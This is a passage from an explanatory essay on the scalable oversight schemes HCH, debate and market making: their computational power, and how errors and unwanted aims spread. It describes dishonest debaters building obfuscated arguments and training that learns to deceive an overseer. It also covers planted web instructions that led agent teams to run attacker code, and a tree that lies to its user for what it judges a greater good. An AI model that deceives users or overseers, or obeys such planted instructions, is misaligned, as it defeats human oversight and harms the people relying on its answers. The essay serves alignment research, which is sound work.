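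A larger experiment followed in November 2025, in which Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (*From Competition to Coordination*) had the same language model play both M and Adv. M gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. Adv then wrote an argument to shift the probability as far as possible, and M answered again. This continued until M's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or M had answered ten times. This test for settling is loose, because M's probability could go from 0.41 to 0.50 to 0.59 and the exchange would end just after it crossed 0.5.

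They tried this with 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, Scruples has real dilemmas from online forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge. The other two sets, on commonsense morality and justice, come from a collection called ETHICS. The table gives the average difference between the accuracy of M's last answer and that of its first, in percentage points:

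| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For GPT on justice, Gho and colleagues print an average of −1.0, but their figures for the five models average −0.3.)

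The gains varied widely between models. Qwen3 14B gained 20.1 points on justice, while the much larger Qwen3 235B gained only 0.4. Most of the Llama gain on TruthfulQA came from the 70B model, which gained 17.0 points, while the other three gained 1.0 on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, by up to 3.5 points. The open GPT model with 120 billion parameters did worse on four of the five sets.

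Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most, because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. They also report that market making reached accuracy up to 8% higher than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

The experiment is weak evidence about Hubinger's scheme because it only prompted the two models and didn't train them, so Adv couldn't learn which arguments change M's answer and M couldn't learn to anticipate them. There was also no human judge, so M gave its own opinion instead of predicting the judge's. The main comparison was with M's first answer, which doesn't separate the effect of Adv's arguments from the benefit of several more attempts at the question.

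Shah's objections therefore remain untested. Circular support, withheld information and shifting arguments all depend on what the two models learn from each other during training. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both models would act in good faith and haven't explored how the method performs against a deceptive arguer.

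## What the results on computational power show

The table lists what each version can compute. Hugh is again an idealized polynomial-time human, and "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the first question.

| Version | Depth | Messages | Memory | Class | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with a fixed number of levels | constant | polynomial text | none | P | exact |
| Tree of polynomial depth | polynomial | polynomial text | none | PSPACE | exact |
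| Weak HCH | unlimited | polynomial text | none | EXP | exact* |
| Weak HCH with growing messages | unlimited | text that can lengthen at each level | none | R | exact* |
| Strong HCH | unlimited | short text with pointers | data that never changes | R | exact* |
| Chain with short notes | unlimited | polynomial text | polynomial, rewritable | PSPACE | exact |
| Chain with a large store | unlimited | polynomial text | exponential, rewritable | EXPSPACE | exact |
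| HCH^P, max-HCH^A, HCH^market | any | any | none | no result | |
| Market making | one argument per question | polynomial text | none | EXP | lower bound |
| Market making with pointers | one argument per question | short text with pointers | data that never changes | R | lower bound |
| Debate | polynomial number of turns | polynomial text | none | PSPACE | exact |
| Debate with cross-examination | polynomial number of turns | polynomial text | saved copies of the debaters | NEXP | lower bound |

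(* if every chain of subquestions ends)

The exact results have matching upper bounds. The lower bounds may rise if somebody finds a better strategy for Hugh, as Hubinger did for weak HCH. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also raised the lower bound for recursive reward modelling, in which a human judges a model's work with that model's help, from NP to PSPACE. Both bounds rose without any change to the schemes themselves, so lower bounds are a poor basis for ranking market making against cross-examination.

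Christiano's three trainable versions have no class because their power depends on the predictor, learner or market inside them.

### Debate and cross-examination

Debate and trees of polynomial depth both reach PSPACE, but a debate checks far fewer cases. Copies of Hugh decide whether a quantified formula is true by trying both values of every variable. In a debate, one side picks the values of the "there is" variables and the other picks the values of the "for every" variables. If there are 100 variables, the two sides make 100 choices and the judge works out only the resulting case. The side that is right can always win if it can find the winning choices.

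Cross-examination lets a debater question copies of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe it as a remedy for ambiguity. Without it, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. A saved copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain set of tiles can cover a square floor 2¹⁰⁰ tiles on each side. The opponent asks one copy of the debater which tile lies at a particular position and asks another copy about the position next to it. Neither copy hears the other's question, so they can give matching answers everywhere only if they follow a complete plan of the floor. The plan is far too large to write down, but the judge needs to see only two tiles. If the claim is false, every plan has a mismatch somewhere, and an opponent with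 unlimited computing power can find it.

### Do the results apply to machines that anyone can build?

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader argued that reaching a large complexity class is bad news. By this argument, an optimal model in HCH, debate or market making would solve problems outside P, and we can't build machines that do that. The existing safety arguments for these schemes are about optimal models, so they don't show that the models we can build are safe.

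The commenter noted that the argument assumes PSPACE is larger than P. Another reader objected that any laptop can solve problems outside P given enough time, but the commenter was referring to what machines can do in practice.

Shah replied that he had always read the classes as an analogy, which is how Irving and colleagues had presented them. On this reading, P stands for what Hugh can do alone, and a larger class stands for what he can do with the scheme's help. The first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems Hugh can't, which Shah found much less plausible.

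He also thought that P, taken literally, describes people badly. A complexity class limits how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time. For example, he can solve any logical formula puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

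Another commenter pointed out that a problem can be in P before anyone knows how to solve it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs very quickly, but the existence of such a program doesn't help someone who is looking for the proof. Similarly, an AI system that invented a fast method for calculating the efficiency of a wind turbine would be useful even though the problem had been in P all along.

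Hubinger answered that he had made the assumptions the proofs needed, and that it was reasonable to read the results as something like analogies. He accepted that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones. He thought this didn't necessarily count against a scheme, but that it meant researchers need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal.

Shah still saw some value in the proofs. He trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if it comes with a proof that it would reach the best policy under ideal conditions, even when those conditions never hold. But he found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because nobody expects Hugh to answer real questions by simulating a Turing machine, whereas real debaters might well narrow a disagreement as they do in the proof.

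On Shah's reading, the table is a reasonable guide to how a scheme could extend human ability. The reader's point about safety remains unanswered, because Hubinger's inductions work only if every answer is exactly right. If a trained model gets even one wrong, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the answers that depend on it.

### Judgment that nobody can write down

The problems in the table have definitions that a computer could apply. Fairness in a contract has no such definition, so somebody has to ask Hugh. Theorists represent such judgment by an oracle, a box that answers questions without revealing how. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers are. Geoffrey Irving, first author on the debate paper, argues that schemes like these are interesting only if their results relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen,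 Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the same requirement from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute.

The requirement excludes a famous result. In theory, a single AI system with no opponent can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns a logical formula into arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The checker can then test the system's claims at random numbers, such as x = 37. This works for a formula, but Hugh cannot say whether a contract would be fair if the answer to "Did both parties sign?" were 37. With a second debater, every variable can stay true or false, so the judge can put an ordinary case to Hugh.

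Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-system method can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. If a result depends on a million judgments all being right, the checker has to check every one. Chen and colleagues' own methods cover two special cases. In the first, which Guan and colleagues also handle, the result stays correct even if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. In the second, the oracle has a simple algebraic form, which may fit a database but does not obviously fit a person.

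Hubinger's results for HCH also relativize, as long as each question put to Hugh is short enough for him to read. If a step of the Turing machine is "Ask Hugh whether this clause is fair", the copy who reaches it can answer the question himself, and the rest of the proof stays the same. The length limit matters most in strong HCH, where a pointer can refer to a million-page contract. Copies can judge its clauses separately, but no single copy can read the whole contract and give Hugh's impression of it.

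### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

The classes for debate also assume that debaters can find any flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, using physics problems that were hard for the judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong although neither could find the faulty step.

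For example, we can replace 8,051 in the question "Is 8,051 prime?" with a number N that has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the range from 2 to the square root of N into 1,024 parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can't tell which one without making progress on factoring N, and a claim picked at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

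A judge might learn to distrust arguments that require factoring, so Barnes and Christiano also give a more general method. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "If A, then F". One of these must be false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After 20 rounds there are over a million claims, and only one is false.

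Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because they were also long and a single mistake could undo them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the last step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

In their analysis, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. MA is much weaker than PSPACE or NEXP. They expect we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

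Exact HCH doesn't have this problem. If Hugh asks his copies to search all 1,024 parts, they find the factor, however many copies it takes. The problem appears when a trained model replaces the lower levels, because it may not know the answers to the subquestions. A reply in the comments on *Debate update* makes this point about iterated amplification. A tree with a bad split and a wrong answer can look the same as one with a good split and a right answer, unless someone expands the whole tree.

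### Guarantees for debaters with limited resources

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by giving up recursion. One debater writes out the entire computation, including a prediction of Hugh's answer wherever it needs his judgment. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and Hugh checks that step. If the computation has T steps, the honest debater's work is at most proportional to T log T, however long its opponent works. The number of questions for Hugh doesn't depend on T, so he might read only a few sentences of a contract of any length.

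The theorem also covers a Hugh whose answers are partly random, and the authors checked this part with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The theorem's main limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps that Hugh can judge. If a model reaches an answer by a shortcut of 1,000 steps that mean nothing to him, but the version he can follow takes a billion, the theorem requires the billion-step version.

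Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring recursion back with a different division of labour:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover announces whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
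3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The prover gains if these show that the earlier probability was off in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the last level, Hugh's judgment takes the place of new probabilities.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose an argument has eight claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 7/8 chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. The prover picks a claim and says that 7/8 is too low, and Hugh checks the claim. Seven times out of eight the claim is true and the prover gains 1/8, but otherwise it loses 7/8, so on average it gains nothing.

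The main theorem depends on how sensitive an argument is to mistakes. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ = 4. For an argument with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

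- If the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and the splits are ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average payoff to the fraction of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by an amount that depends on η and on the number of subclaims.

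An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this. Only the first guarantee needs stability. If every available split is unstable, the protocol rejects the prover's argument even when it is true, but instability doesn't make it accept false ones.

The computation required is a more serious limit. The payoffs are meaningful only if η is smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η². In counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, for example, the total is right only if the counts for both halves are right, so ρ = 2, and there are 100 levels. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is then about 4 × 10⁻³¹, and the bound on the estimator's work exceeds 10⁶⁰ steps, far more than searching the whole tree would take.

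More stable arguments do better, but the number of subclaims also matters. With ρ = 4, the bound grows by a factor of 16 per level, so it can beat writing out the whole argument only if each split has more than 16 subclaims. The bound also contains a factor of q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per split, and this is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for q = 17. This factor doesn't grow with the depth of the argument, so very long arguments still benefit in theory. The calculation suggests that the guarantee is far from practical, although a trained estimator might need much less work than the proof allows for.

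In comments on the protocol, Irving explains that both debaters also need access to the same heuristics, and that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

### What HCH has instead

No version of HCH appears to have a comparable theorem. The exact classes in the table assume perfect copies, and the results for market making assume an optimal M. The strategies behind the larger classes would be hard to protect in this way. Hubinger's strategy for EXP has as many levels as the Turing machine has steps, and most answers depend on at least two exact replies. With ρ = 2 and 2¹⁰⁰ levels, the payoff for honesty would be too small to matter.

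Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up the evaluation of a huge computation whose branches one could in principle follow in full. For HCH, this computation is the exact tree. Safety then depends on whether the full computation would be safe despite some errors, and on whether training on the faster scheme produces something close to that computation. The debate theorems address only the second question. Irving warns that systematic bias in the human answers can make the full computation unsafe regardless of training.

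## How errors and unwanted aims can spread through each version

Irving's warning concerns a bias that every copy of Hugh shares. A tree can also pursue an aim that none of its copies wants. Each Hugh may try to help whoever asked him, while the final answer promotes the aim of an argument that happened to spread easily from copy to copy, or of a program that the copies ran without knowing what it did. A persuasive message can do more damage than an arithmetic error because it also changes what its readers ask and pass on.

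### Messages that win by persuading

In an example from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a copy of Hugh far down the tree ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument for X. The copy above him finds this compelling and passes it on, and so does the next one. How far the message travels depends on how persuasive it is, which may have little to do with whether it is true. A huge tree produces many such messages, and copies who receive several must choose which to pass on. Any message that reaches the top has been chosen over others many times, even though nobody in the tree meant any harm.

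Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 100 of the billion people in the lowest level of the earlier ten-level tree write a message of this kind. Eight other people must pass each message on before the top Hugh sees it. If 90 of the messages have a 50% chance of getting past each person, fewer than one of them should arrive on average. If the other ten have a 90% chance, about four should arrive. The more persuasive messages would then be 10% of those written at the bottom and over 90% of those expected to reach the top.

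By the same arithmetic, selection can favour true messages. If readers pass on true messages 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, eight readers improve the odds of a true message over a false one by a factor of about 26. Selection is therefore dangerous mainly on questions where Hugh can't tell true messages from false ones. On those questions, being false doesn't make a message less likely to be passed on, and its author can make it more exciting than an accurate message could be.

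Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that Wentworth relied too much on experience with human institutions. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of organizations by conflicts of interest, and real organizations also have to pay every coordinator. In theory, HCH has neither problem, because all the copies want the same things and extra copies are free. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers by reflex, which makes those answers more likely to spread. His experience is good evidence that shared goals don't guarantee coordination, but it doesn't show how often persuasive falsehoods would win out over true answers.

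Another commenter suggested using 90% or 99% of the copies to supervise the rest, which no human organization could afford. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to design and carry out this supervision itself, and that this seems about as hard as alignment.

A more promising defence is to let the copies run experiments. If Hugh works in a laboratory, some false claims will fail a test however well somebody argues for them. Wentworth says he would be much more optimistic about such a tree. He also expects copies of himself to watch for persuasive nonsense, but he gives this little weight because most people would expect the same of their own copies and most would probably be wrong.

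### Programs with aims of their own

Christiano's *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019) considers a danger that doesn't require Hugh to believe anything false. In Hubinger's proofs, each copy looks up one rule and carries out one step of a program. Working this way gives HCH its computational power, but it also lets the copies run a program that makes plans and pursues goals, which none of them can tell from his own step.

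Such a program can start without anyone intending it. Suppose Hugh has his copies search through billions of forecasting programs and keep those with the best record. A program with its own aims could do well until Hugh relies on it, like the strategies in a logical inductor. In another example, from a philosopher's analysis of the problem, a copy uses an automatic theorem prover to check his model of the world. The prover returns a proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of him unless he acts in a certain way. If he can't find an error in the proof or its assumptions, he may give in.

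Christiano hopes that a tree can know more than anything running inside it. His *Towards formalizing universality* introduces a property called ascription universality, which a question-answering system A has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. The definition covers every reasonable way to ascribe beliefs to C, such as studying its code, because C may be built to hide what it believes when asked. It would be unreasonable, for example, to say that a program that always prints "yes" knows Fermat's Last Theorem. If a computation inside the tree is set up to mislead Hugh, it contains information about why the trick should work. A universal HCH would have this information too and could recognize the trick. Christiano believes the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

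He also proposes a procedure that uses the property, called filtered HCH:

1. A copy of Hugh answers a question with the help of further copies, as usual, and the system keeps a transcript.
2. Other copies look for the best argument that something in the transcript is harmful.
3. Given this argument, they decide whether to treat the transcript as harmful. The system repeats the check three times and follows the majority.
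4. If the majority finds the transcript harmful, the system returns an error symbol instead of the answer.

The checkers use filtered HCH themselves, so the system also checks their helpers. The checkers treat everything in the transcript as suspect, unlike the copies who wrote it, who relied on the replies they received.

Suppose an ordinary computation turns harmful with probability ε, and a check takes k times as much work and so turns harmful with probability kε. If three checks vote and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 3(kε)². With k = 10 and ε = 0.1%, this is 0.03%, so the vote is safer than the computation it judges. With ε = 1%, it is about 2.8%, so the vote is more likely to fail than the computation. Because the checkers answer only yes or no, they avoid the difficulty reliability amplification has with questions that have many good answers.

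This check again depends on the three checkers making independent errors. If a transcript contains an argument that would persuade any Hugh, it may convince all three that nothing is wrong. Christiano's definition doesn't rule this out either, because it depends on which system we would trust, and we might trust one whose arguments are convincing but invalid. He needs other methods to keep such arguments away from Hugh.

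Hubinger points out another problem that arises when a trained model replaces the copies. Training may search for a way to deceive the overseer and store only the result, as a table of what to say in each situation. Nobody would ascribe a deceptive plan to a table, so the overseer must be better informed than the whole training process, not just the finished model.

Christiano is optimistic mainly because people design the safeguards for a purpose, so the safeguards should make better use of extra computation than dangers that arise by accident. This is plausible when Hugh stumbles upon a harmful argument, but less reassuring when he runs a large search for whatever impresses him, because extra computation also makes that search better at finding things that fool him. Shah, who summarized the proposal, said he didn't understand it well and wanted a more concrete example of how a harmful computation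 could run on top of well-meaning people.

### Short messages and piecemeal reading

Voting can't help against a text that would mislead every copy who reads it. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for making such texts rarer and harder to find. The main idea is to limit how much any one copy reads. Messages can be very short, or copies can each examine part of a long message, as in meta-execution, so that no copy reads all of it.

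William Saunders, who has analysed this approach, reports Christiano's view that only very short messages are certain to be safe, perhaps six common words. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁸ six-word messages, while 280 characters allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ messages, even with only lower-case letters and spaces. Nobody could test every message in either set on a person, but it's hard to imagine six ordinary words that would change a thoughtful person's goals.

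A short message that can't persuade Hugh by itself can still make him curious enough to ask for more. A limit on message length therefore works best if copies also can't build up a long argument over many replies.

Protecting every copy may also fail to protect the tree as a whole. Suppose an attacker writes a program into the text that the copies analyse, and their rules for handling pieces of text are flexible enough to run it. Each copy reads a symbol and follows a sensible rule, but the tree returns whatever the attacker's program computes. Attackers can exploit a similar weakness in software, taking control of a program by running fragments of the program's own code in a new order. A commenter who raised this problem credits Saunders with the further point that copies who see very little may also find it harder to notice such an attack.

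As in meta-execution, a tree that reads in pieces loses Hugh's tacit knowledge, which tasks such as translation depend on. Wei Dai concludes that amplification can either break tasks into pieces small enough to be safe or use everything that people can do, but not both. In reply, Christiano narrows the goal to finding safe alternatives to particular methods, such as reinforcement learning. He doesn't claim that these alternatives would match an AI system that learns from whole human performances. Such a system would still produce noticeably better translations.

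As another precaution, Hugh could follow a rulebook and refuse dangerous kinds of question, such as those about politics or how to respond to threats. This prevents some failures, but the tree then can't help with political questions, and its users will still have to respond to threats without its help. An outsider with a powerful AI system might also find a question that looks harmless but leads the copies to a dangerous one.

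### The same message in each version

Suppose Hugh is comparing transit plans and asks a copy of himself to look up land prices. The copy instead replies, "The tram plan hides a disaster. Tell everyone," and adds a false argument that would convince most Hughs. Except where a researcher is named, the steps below are inferred from how the versions work, not from experiments.

| Version | How the alarm can travel | How long it can last |
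|---|---|---|
| Finite tree | up in replies, and down in later subquestions | until the top Hugh answers |
| Weak HCH | the same, through any number of levels | until the chains end, if they do |
| Strong HCH | also through unread data and persuaded copies | as long as someone holds a pointer |
| Shared store | to anyone who reads the entry | until someone removes it |
| HCH^market | through replies that traders push up the list | as long as traders can profit from it |
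| Market making | from Adv to Hugh, then into M | until someone retrains M |

In a finite tree, the copy directly above can stop the alarm by leaving it out of his reply. If he believes it, he may also mention it in his next subquestion, which spreads it to a branch unrelated to land prices. The number of levels limits how far it can go. Nothing remains after the top Hugh has answered, but if Hugh always responds the same way, asking the same question tomorrow will produce the same alarm.

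Errors can spread along the same paths in weak HCH, but a persuaded copy can send the alarm down a chain of any length. One commenter expects lasting messages to be ones that repair their own copying errors. A pattern of flashing lights that makes people copy it would stop working after a small error, but an appeal to fear or loyalty can survive rough paraphrase because each reader fills in what is missing from their own feelings. The most durable messages might therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human concerns. If questions can loop, an alarm may not need an author, like the self-copying answer in the comments on *Humans consulting HCH*.

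Pointers let the alarm travel up inside a plan nobody has read, without persuading anyone on the way. A pointer to the persuaded copy is worse in one respect, because he can answer objections and adapt the argument to each new reader. But strong HCH also provides a good defence, because the pointer to that copy as he was before he found the argument still works. A suspicious Hugh can question both states and find out what changed the copy's mind. The system can't correct the old message, but it can list everyone who opened it and would have to warn each of them.

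With a shared store, nobody has to pass the alarm on. Once it is in the store, it reaches copies in other branches whose supervisors never saw it. If nobody clears the store between questions, the alarm can also affect a different user's answer. But one correction can reach everyone too, especially if the system marks work that relied on the old entry. A cache is riskier when a trained model replaces the perfect copies, because it can turn one unlucky reply into the standard reply to that question.

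In HCH^market, the trader who pushed "none found" up the list of answers can do the same with the alarm. If Hugh repeats it, she has more to spend on the next question. Other traders can promote a rebuttal if they know one and expect Hugh to understand it. The alarm therefore lasts as long as traders can profit from promoting it, even if no record of the original message remains.

In market making, if an alarming argument convinces Hugh during training, M learns to predict the resulting belief. The user, who has only M, then gets that belief without the argument to inspect. A later Adv could have earned a reward for finding a rebuttal during training, but nobody is rewarded for finding one after training.

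Removing the store or shortening the tree cuts off some of these paths, but it also removes ways to correct a mistake. The most useful arrangement seems to be letting a reader go back to an earlier state and question it, since this helps with correction and gives the alarm few new paths.

### What happens in groups of language-model agents

Experiments with language models offer some evidence on how a group's structure affects its performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. When agents worked independently and the system only combined their results, errors were 17.2 times as high as with a single agent, by the paper's measure. When a central agent handed out the work and reviewed the results, errors were 4.4 times as high. On a task that required a long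 sequence of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

The factor of 17.2 reflects errors that nobody caught before the results were combined. It can't be due to errors spreading between agents, because the independent agents couldn't talk to each other. For HCH, this supports having the copy above check each reply, but it doesn't show how often that copy would accept a persuasive falsehood.

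Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made some agents produce errors. A hierarchy, in which one agent directed two others who could also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of its performance, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. This again suggests that it helps if whoever is at the top has more than one source to compare. In a deep tree, though, the faulty copy may be the only one who has worked on his question.

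The closest experiment to Wentworth's story involves planted instructions. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) put hostile instructions where one agent in a team would read them, such as on a web page. That agent reported what it had found, the coordinating agent acted on the report, and another agent ran the attacker's code. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, web-based attacks succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the program that coordinated the team. Some attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted such instructions on their own. A group can therefore do something harmful that each member would refuse to do, because each sees only a part that looks like normal work.

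Harm can also spread without a hostile message. In the cluster mix-up that Lyu and colleagues recorded, the fault spread through the cluster's shared state, so a message filter would not have caught it.

These results are only indirect evidence about HCH because none of the agents was trained to imitate one careful person. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a model may obey a sentence on a web page that Hugh would recognize as a trick. Hugh might fall for flattery or fear that has no effect on a model. The agents also had specialized roles and tools. The teams were too small to reproduce the pressure in Wentworth's argument, which comes from selection among an enormous number of messages. A better test would use the same person, or a model that closely imitates one, throughout a deep tree, insert some false but persuasive replies, and measure how far they spread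 compared with true ones.

### A faithful tree that deceives the user

All these safeguards are meant to catch a copy or a program that has gone wrong. Collman's objection about the altruistic Hugh who answers a trivial question with a cure for cancer suggests that the tree could also mislead its user when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and Hugh knows that the answer "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. A Hugh who cares about the world writes "42", and so does a perfect HCH, which follows his values but fails at the task.

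Such cases needn't be so contrived. The copies of Hugh in a vast tree may find that answering a different question would do a thousand times as much good as answering the one the user asked. They may also conclude that the user would misuse the truth. We can't rule this out by choosing a Hugh who has never deceived anyone, because he has never had the knowledge and resources of a huge tree. His values may stay the same while the best way to serve them changes, much as a person might do things with a trillion dollars that they would never do on an ordinary income.

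This also makes corruption harder to detect. If a user catches HCH in a lie, a harmful program may have caused it, or Hugh may have honestly believed the lie was for the user's good. The user can't tell which, and may not accept the second explanation even if it is true.

One response is to instruct Hugh to stick to the question. An early version of HCH might only have to help with alignment research, and an obedient assistant would be enough for that. But the original argument for trusting HCH was that it does what Hugh would do, and following this instruction means doing something else when Hugh would want to depart from his instructions. Checking that every answer stays on topic doesn't change what he wants, so if he believes the user must learn the number 42, he may look for an on-topic answer that conveys it.

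A better reply is to choose a Hugh who regards honesty as binding, since he would answer "Paris" and, if the format allowed it, explain his concern. The developers would then have to predict how he behaves when he believes an honest answer will cause a disaster. Alignment research raises many questions about how to build more powerful AI systems, and such a question could put him in that position.
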